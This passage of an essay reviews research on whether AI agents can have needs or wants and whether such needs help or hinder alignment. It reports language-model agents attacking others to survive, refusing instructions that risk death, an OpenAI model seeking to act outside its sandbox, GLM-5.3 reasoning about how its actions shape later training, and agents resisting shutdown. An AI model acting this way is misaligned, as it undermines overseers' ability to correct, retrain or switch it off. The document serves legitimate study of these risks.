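They argue that a language model is not an individual because it does not produce itself. Its activity doesn't affect it directly, since the network is the same after an answer as before. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model fails the condition of normativity because it does not generate its own norms or goals. And it is only partly the source of what it does, since it starts when a prompt arrives and stops when its answer is complete.

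Software can make up for some of this. An agent program gives the model tools, stores notes for it, and has it split a goal into steps and check its own work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goal. Unlike the model, which has only the notes, he still gets hungry and has a grievance of his own. They call a language model "a library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose.

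Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this conclusion depends on one's theory of mind. They say it is difficult to deny that language models are agents if thinking is computation over internal representations. So the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the enactive conditions. It also doesn't permanently rule out software agents, because Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a network of habits can sustain an identity, as a metabolism does. For example, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence about GPT right does so partly to go on being a philosopher, rather than to stay alive.

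### A predictor that barely sees what it does

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply active inference to language models. They argue that training resembles perception, because the model changes until the text it receives surprises it less. They count the model's answers as actions, because people publish them, follow the plans in them and feed them into other software, and some of the results end up in the text that trains later models. The model mostly lacks a quick way to learn from the effects of its actions. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and little of what the old one had caused got back into the training.

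Giovanni Pezzulo and others think the difference is more fundamental. They argue that things matter to living beings because living beings learn by acting on the world. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference may mostly disappear as models learn more from the effects of their own outputs. They expected new models to train on web pages that old ones had written, then on conversations with users, and eventually on each exchange as it happened. Models would then become more aware of themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find herself on the screens by waving. They also predicted that models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to build one in.

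The prediction about changing the world is the weaker of the two. When a developer trains a model to predict text, the text is already fixed, so training rewards correct predictions but never actions that make the text easier to predict. Training on web pages written by an earlier model doesn't change this, because the earlier model gets no credit for having written them. Reinforcement learning does give credit for the effects of actions, which partly closes the loop between the model and the world, at least during training, but it usually rewards success at tasks rather than making the world predictable.

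A drive towards predictability wouldn't give a model needs anyway. Kulveit tells Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a bit and then try to make its surroundings more predictable, which is roughly what SMiRL did. Animals do more because they also have fixed predictions, such as that their body will stay at a certain temperature, and learned ones, such as that they will wear a sweater on a cold day.

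A language model has no fixed predictions about a body, but it has learned many about how people behave. When it predicts what a helpful assistant or a starving castaway would say next, it produces those words. On the active inference view, imitation could therefore be a way of wanting, although the want would last only as long as the text led the model to predict it.

Some supporters of the theory leave self-maintenance out of their criteria for agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026, in *Active Inference*), who include Friston, call an AI system an agent if it acts on beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its model of the world, and an observer can trace those actions to its internal states. A system could meet all three conditions without doing anything to stay in existence.

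### Wanting as finishing the job

Some AI safety researchers hold that want-like behaviour comes with the ability to finish long, difficult tasks, whatever the agent is made of. Suppose an agent has to organise a conference. The hall floods, the main speaker withdraws and the bank blocks a payment. The agent could not have planned for all of this, so to succeed it must notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same aim. An agent that does this reliably behaves as if it wants the conference to happen. On this account, early chatbots seemed to want very little because they lacked this ability, which also made them bad at long projects.

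OpenAI describes behaviour of this kind in a model that can work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. The newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Critics answer that the claim is close to true by definition. The same agent would have cancelled the conference just as persistently if somebody had asked it to, so the prompt controls what it wants. They add that a chess program plans far ahead but does nothing to stop anyone from ending the game.

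Proponents also claim, more controversially, that the agent's aim may differ from both what its developers trained it for and what its users asked for. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, but people want good food and company. Finishing long tasks shows only that an agent can hold on to an aim. Supporting the more disputed claim would require evidence of an aim that nobody put in the prompt.

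### Starving agents on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for one such aim, survival. They had eight models control agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no goal.

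When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. Once they had enough food, those run by GPT-4.1-mini settled near it, while those run by GPT-4o kept travelling around the grid. Masumori and Ikegami measured where the agents went but not whether they were seeking information, so the travelling that looks like curiosity may have another cause.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In some trials, the instructions included one extra sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

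| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

These figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are from the paper's table, but the text has them the other way round. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of the ordinary trials, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared in any of them.

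Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, since it mostly stopped when an extra sentence told it that it was playing a game. The comparison with people gives this some support, because they also fight harder for their lives than for a win. But the energy rules were the same in both conditions, so an agent that needed the energy would have needed it just as much in the game. The numbers are also small. The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o's attacks dropped from five to one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

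In another experiment, the agents had instructions to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, and according to the instructions, an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time when the path was safe, but only 33.3 per cent of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions. Average compliance across all eight models dropped from 94 per cent without poison to 65 per cent with it.

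An agent that refuses to enter the poison may care only about the treasure, which it can't collect if it dies. Its hesitation would be reasonable, since the agents that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route. A better test would make dying help with the task, for example by having the treasure pass to a waiting partner when its carrier dies. An agent that still held back would be giving up the task to stay alive.

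Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that models pick up reasoning about survival when they learn to predict human writing, which is full of it. Their instructions encouraged this reasoning by using the words "die" and "kill" and asking for the agent's thoughts and feelings at every step. Preliminary runs whose instructions said only "attack" gave similar results, but the agents still read that they could die. A more informative test would also remove death from the instructions and say only that an agent whose counter reaches zero takes no further turns.

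### Twelve weeks on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave agents something closer to a real metabolism. Six language-model agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each call to the model used part of the agent's budget, and an agent whose budget ran out counted as dead. The agents kept a lasting memory and could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act. They could also post online, write programs and sell things.

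None of the agents earned enough to keep going on a starting balance of $600, so the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first sale came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami.

Masumori and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' early design and partly to the internet, where sign-up forms and phone checks are designed for human users. They also noticed that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding and solving, on its own, the problems that would keep it running. Organisms are nearly the opposite, since a bacterium can do very little except stay alive and divide.

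The agents did become more active on their own. Almost all their messages were replies at first, but later most were spontaneous, which the researchers defined as sent when nobody had posted for 15 minutes. The steep rise, however, followed a change in the instructions. The original software's instructions described each agent as a personal assistant that should stay silent unless addressed and should not "pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers replaced these instructions, telling the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the new instructions from behaviour that arose by itself. The agents had also been on a budget before the change, so the threat of running out was not enough to overcome the old instructions.

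The files come closer than the budget to what enactivists mean by an identity. At the start of each session, sami reads its self-description, which it has rewritten as a message to "the next self who wakes up", and may revise it. The description therefore helps to produce the agent that maintains it. But unlike a habit, the file lasts even if nobody uses it, as Otto's notebook does.

### Reasoning about later training

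Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe another possible kind of self-maintenance. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and noticed it while reading transcripts of routine tests. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that developers might use its output for training, and that its actions could therefore shape later models. It sometimes considered that a bad action now could make similar ones more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account when choosing what to do. The tests did not mention training, and nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning.

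GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that it keeps those goals afterwards. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked developers to exclude its output from training. In others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

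None of this is about staying switched on. But behaviour in reinforcement learning is somewhat like a habit in the enactive sense, because rewarded behaviour becomes more likely and the alternatives fade. If a model's reasoning about training led it to behave in a way that training then reinforced, that pattern of behaviour would help to maintain itself. This may be the nearest a language model comes to self-maintenance, provided that the reasoning does affect how training changes the model. The GLM-5.3 transcripts can't show that it does, because they come from tests. Once training ended, nothing would wear the pattern away, so it would also stop being precarious.

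Højmark and Newman's best guess is a simpler one, that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to work out what earns reward. Apollo Research has also found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation over the course of this kind of training. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 could help test the explanation. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the two share a base model, and Z.ai credits later training for GLM-5.3's improvements. If GLM-5.2 reasons about training much less often than GLM-5.3, the text that both models learned from can't be the whole explanation.

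### Imitation, tasks or self-maintenance?

| Explanation | What should change a model's want-like behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The wording of its instructions, even if nothing else changes |
| Training for tasks | More reinforcement learning and longer tasks, with survival mattering only as a means to finish them |
| Self-maintenance | What the system really depends on to keep running, whatever the wording and with or without a task |

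Imitation explains the survival simulation fairly well, since one added sentence may have removed most of GPT-4o's attacks. It can't be the only cause, because all eight models learned from large amounts of human text, yet some killed their neighbour and others fed it. Differences in later training probably account for some of this variation. Training for tasks is also consistent with the model that kept trying to get round its sandbox, the OpenLife agents' greater skill at problems somebody had set them, and probably GLM-5.3's reasoning. Self-maintenance isn't needed to explain any of these results.

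It would be hard for self-maintenance to show up in agents like these. Suppose two copies of an agent read that they have $2 left, but the researchers secretly plan to refill one account. Apart from chance, the two will behave alike, because the model responds only to the text it gets. By contrast, a shortage directly changes how Egbert's simulated bacterium swims. For something similar to happen in a language model, running short would have to interfere with how the model itself works, as badly chosen digits slowed learning in Man, Damasio and Neven's network.

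The evidence counts most against the view that only self-maintaining things can have goals. When an agent looks for a way out of its sandbox, the goal is harder to attribute to its developers than when a program plays chess, because they built the sandbox to keep the agent in. Defenders of the view can reply that leaving the sandbox was only a means to a task that a person had set. But then they have to explain why a bacterium's aims are its own even though they come from natural selection, while a model's aims belong to someone else because they come from training. Their best answer is that the bacterium needs its sugar, whereas the model doesn't need to finish its task. That is true, but it shows only that the model lacks needs, and it could still have wants.

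We can learn much less from these agents about whether self-maintenance is *enough* for having goals, because none of them maintains itself. They also don't show whether designing agents to maintain themselves is useful. The OpenLife agents didn't become good at looking after themselves, but the researchers ran no similar agents without a budget, so it isn't clear whether the budget helped them, held them back or made no difference.

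## Would artificial agents with needs of their own be easier or harder to align?

The designers of OpenLife gave their agents a budget to see whether the agents could keep themselves going. Other researchers, who work on AI alignment, hope that giving machines needs would make them safer. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, even in situations its designers didn't foresee. An agent with needs might understand why things matter to people and come to care about them. But it would also have something to lose, and might act against the people in charge to protect it.

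### Why needs might help

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that systems hack their rewards because they lack motivation that arises from within. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its sensors register no mess could switch off its camera, and it has no reason of its own not to. People also chase pleasure in ways that harm them, but Kiefer thinks they can act for other reasons, while a reinforcement learner has only its reward. He expects more capable learners to hack their rewards more, if anything.

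Kiefer doesn't think a homeostatic reward would solve this. He grants that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. But a fixed program would still determine what it pursued, whereas living things can change even their own set points, for example by changing their habits. He attributes this difference to physics. Engineers design digital computers so that random fluctuations in the hardware don't affect the program. In living bodies, he argues, such fluctuations help move the creature to act, and lead it to explore and outgrow its earlier goals. He therefore thinks real motivation would need "mortal computation", in which the software can't outlast the hardware it runs on.

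Kiefer thinks only agents with needs of their own could hold values, so only they could share ours. He calls this sharing of values deep alignment and considers it necessary for any alignment people could trust. He doesn't think it is enough, since by his account plankton are deeply aligned with humans. He also urges great caution about creating complex artificial life.

The diagnosis of reward hacking is doubtful, because the rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation had living bodies, and their motivation arose within them as much as any animal's does. The ability to revise its deepest goals might help an agent accept correction, but it might also lead the agent to drop the values people had given it.

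In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Kiefer, make a claim that is easier to test. They propose building reinforcement learners whose sensors, motors and decision-making can be damaged, and which can die permanently. To last in an unpredictable world, such an agent has to keep its options open, which they measure as empowerment over a long period. Its options depend partly on other agents, and two agents that cooperate can often do more than either could alone, so the agent gains by keeping its partners able to act. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, because it is part of the world and has no fixed boundary. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect an agent that has learned that some damage can't be undone to avoid irreversible gambles, which are among the most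 dangerous things a powerful AI could do.

An agent that cares for others because they are useful may stop when they are no longer useful. A farmer looks after his cows, but he may sell them if he switches to wheat. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that cooperation is beneficial in "sufficiently interdependent" settings, but an AI that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines would depend on people much less. They also say that the agent benefits when others keep their "integrity and controllability". People want an AI to protect their integrity, but probably not their controllability.

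### Does seeing a need lead to helping?

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs would share food. They based their simplest world on an experiment with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, had food, and its partner could only wait. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step. The possessor could eat, which made its own energy high, or pass the food, which did the same for the partner.

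The possessor's drive was the surprise of its energy level under a preference of 0.95 for high and 0.05 for low, so low energy was worse by 2.94 nats. Some possessors could see the partner's energy. For others, the researchers tied the partner's state to the possessor's own drive:

D = D of possessor + 0.5 × D of partner

A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. Only the possessors with the tie learned to share. Those that could only see the partner's energy let it run down, as did those with neither.

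Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food instead of eating it, it has a 10 per cent chance of low energy, which raises its drive by 0.29 nats on average. It gets nothing in return unless the tie is present, in which case feeding the partner lowers the possessor's drive by 1.47 nats. For a possessor that looks one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would have been enough to make sharing worthwhile.

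The result was the same when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In one version, the possessor couldn't read its partner's energy directly and had to infer it from an outward expression, which it learned to do by matching its own expressions to its own energy. Possessors that inferred the partner's need but had no tie to it kept the pair alive for about 350 steps. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so these possessors probably gave almost no help. Possessors with the tie kept both alive for more than 2,000 steps on average.

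Unsurprisingly, an agent ignores information that doesn't affect its reward. The result from a third world, an open field, is more informative because there the agents could help each other. Either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so both stood to gain from a habit of rescue. Yet agents without the tie still didn't learn to help. The benefit may have been too rare for them to discover, since each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

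Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work in support of their proposal, and it does support the idea that an agent will help if another's distress becomes part of its own. But Yoshida and Man built this link into the agents and chose its weight. Agents without the link had the same needs and let their partners starve, which counts against the idea that vulnerability alone leads to care.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a smaller, hand-built agent that plans but doesn't learn. In a one-step choice, the agent passed its food to its partner once the weight on the partner's distress reached about 0.91. Helping left it with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79. The helping stopped when Sanyal cut the agent's link to its partner's distress or fed a wrong reading of the partner's energy into that link. In a longer task, agents helped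 at weights of 0.25 and above if staying alive used little energy. If it used more, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue.

Active inference agents also need to value a partner, and not only predict it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had pairs of agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Each agent scored its moves by

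G = (1 − λ) × G for itself + λ × G for the other

When both agents had a λ of 0.7, they cooperated in 99 per cent of rounds. Agents with a λ of 0 mostly cheated, even after they had learned to predict their opponents. When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, the first cooperated and the second cheated in every round. Better predictions couldn't protect the first agent, because its concern was fixed. The researchers set λ from outside and say it does not arise from the agent's own needs.

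### Would such an agent let people switch it off?

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without needing anything, because nearly any goal is easier to reach if the agent pursuing it is still running. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this standard argument before language models existed, and Chin (2026) reviews it in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Survival here is only a means to another goal, which may be why language-model agents with no bodies already act to preserve themselves in some tests. They did so in 26 per cent of episodes in *SurvAIval* (2026).

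For an agent built to maintain itself, survival could be an end. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, writes the difference as two things an agent might maximise:

survival as an end: a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …

survival as a means: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here aₜ is 1 if the agent is alive at step t and 0 if it isn't, while rₜ is its reward for something else, such as delivering coffee. Both agents may avoid being switched off in the same way. Altman's method for telling them apart fits a statistical model to records of each agent's history and measures how closely the parts of that model depend on one another. It separated the two kinds perfectly in small grid worlds, but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one set of control agents. Because it relies on records of actions and rewards, it can't distinguish agents whose records are the same.

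An experimenter could instead separate survival from the task by offering to replace a coffee robot with a newer one that will certainly deliver the coffee. A robot that wants to survive only so that it can deliver the coffee has no reason to object, but one that wants to survive for its own sake does. The second robot is harder to align because its developers can't remove its reason to resist by changing its task. Chin similarly argues that if self-preservation is a side effect of a goal, developers can change the goal, the available actions or the supervision, but if it comes from an inner drive, they have to restrain the drive itself.

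Needs also prolong competition for resources. The coffee robot needs electricity only until it has delivered the coffee, but a robot that has to maintain itself needs electricity and spare parts for as long as it exists, and people want those too.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a learner can come to value the steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. In one example, people want an agent to shut down, but it learns to value the steps that lead to shutdown and stays on so that it can keep taking them. People might also give an agent a survival goal on purpose. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), well-meaning people might do so because they want a more human-like companion.

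Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share people's priorities. This doesn't remove the problem, because a powerful agent can have a stake in the world and still resist shutdown. The caution they hope for could even make resistance more likely, since a mortal agent can't reverse its own death. Developers could promise to restart an ordinary program from a saved copy, but they probably couldn't promise this to a machine of the kind Kiefer describes, whose software dies with its hardware. However, it would also be harder for such a machine to escape by copying itself.

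### An agent that learns to ask for protection

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent, the Embodied Mortal Agent, whose survival depends on how it talks to others. Its health starts at 350 and never goes up, and it dies permanently at zero. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request, worded politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse in silence, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal to its own vulnerability, or answer and propose protection as a fair exchange. If the partner agrees to protect it, the agent takes no damage from ageing in that encounter. Answering lowers the agent's health by 1.75 units, and appealing without answering lowers it by 0.25.

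The agent estimates from experience how likely each reply is to win protection. It then chooses a reply by comparing how long it could expect to live after each one if it stayed silent and got no more help. Half of the agents grew up among partners that responded best to an appeal after a polite request and to an exchange after a businesslike one. The other half grew up among partners with the opposite habits. After 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite ways of speaking, and they used them with partners they had never met.

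Chen and Chen then changed one part of the agent at a time, using 200 trained agents and later another 200, with similar results.

| Change | Result in the first 200 agents |
|---|---|
| Shuffle which wording went with which outcome in the agent's memory | It mostly lost its preference for the wording that worked |
| Make it ignore its own health when choosing | Its choices shifted less when its health changed, by about 5 percentage points |
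| Make it ignore its history with one unusual partner | It lived 3.1 fewer rounds |
| Restore its health after every encounter, and reward protection with points | It still chose wording that won protection, but the benefit to its health didn't carry over |

The last change is the most relevant to alignment. The agent kept using persuasive wording even when it was no longer mortal, as long as something else rewarded it for getting protection. Mortality made the effects build up. In mortal agents, choosing words to suit the request and the partner added 1.3 rounds of life over a 40-round test. The comparison can't show how agents that had never been mortal would have learned to speak, because all of the agents learned while they could die.

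The agent had reason to pay attention to each partner and to treat an unusual one as an individual, which could be grounds for hope about needs. It also answered 70 per cent of requests, even though answering reduced its health. But it treated language as a tool for getting protection, which could be grounds for worry. On about 27 per cent of rounds, it refused to help and still asked for protection. Less skilful agents, which ignored wording and partner, answered more requests (77 per cent).

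The worried reading fits the design better. The agent learned what partners respond to, but nothing in its calculations represents how they are doing, so it had no reason to care about them. Its appeals were true, since it was running down within the simulation. It also had no way to exaggerate, make threats or resist being switched off, and its partners were scripted programs. A more revealing experiment would let the agent misreport its health and test whether it did so when partners gave more to agents that seemed close to death.

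### Small needs, shared needs or curiosity alone

An agent can have needs without wanting to survive, so designers might keep needs safe by limiting them. If reward comes only from relieving needs, an agent whose needs are met has nothing more to gain. It then has no reason to avoid being switched off, provided that its designers treat shutdown as simply the end of rewards. They could therefore meet its needs before switching it off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a related result for idealised agents, which seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

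This safety disappears if designers add a penalty for dying, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did, or reward long-term empowerment, as Christov-Moore and colleagues propose. An agent penalised for dying can always make itself a little safer. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of running out of power. A spare charger that cuts the chance to 0.01 per cent lowers the expected penalty by about 1, and another that cuts it to 0.0001 per cent lowers it by about 0.01. A small penalty for each extra resource would stop the hoarding once the gains were this small, but only if the main danger is a flat battery. If the main danger is that people will switch the agent off, control over people would make it safer. Metoyer's button also showed that agents can satisfy limited needs without doing what the needs are for. Supporters of limited needs would have to show that a trained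 agent stops gathering resources once it has enough, and accepts shutdown even when it is hungry.

Tying an agent's needs to human welfare has better experimental support, because tying agents' needs to a partner's did make them share. But the effect depends on how much weight the agent gives the other's comfort. At 0.5, it gives up one unit of its own comfort only if the other gains more than two. Yoshida and Man's possessors that had the tie but couldn't see the partner's energy fed it whether or not it was hungry, and people may not want that kind of care. When the possessor judged need from the partner's outward expression, an agent able to alter that expression could have relieved its own share of the distress without feeding the partner. In a convincing demonstration, the agent would leave the signal of need alone even though it could fake it, keep sharing when food was scarce, and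 stop helping when the person asked.

Designers could instead leave out survival and keep curiosity. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) found that an idealised knowledge-seeking agent, unlike a reinforcement learner, would not use the delusion box to change what it observed. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked this way.

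But an agent that is switched off learns nothing more, so curiosity gives it a reason to stay on. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) classes self-preservation as a product of curiosity and empowerment together, and resource gathering as a product of empowerment. The argument is plausible, but it is conceptual and the paper doesn't test it with an experiment. *Existential Indifference* (2026) goes further than leaving survival out, and proposes training agents to place no value on their own continuation. Such training might stop an agent from valuing survival for its own sake, but the agent may still want to stay on to see how its experiment turns out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. This avoids more of the danger, but gives up curiosity in the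 sense of acting to gain information.

Curiosity may even be harder for others to satisfy than an ordinary goal. The coffee robot can accept a replacement because the coffee still arrives, but epistemic value includes only what the agent itself expects to learn, so a colleague who finishes the experiment is no substitute. To show that curiosity without a survival drive is safe, researchers would have to give such an agent an easy way to delay shutdown, order it to shut down just before a result it had worked towards, and find that it didn't delay.
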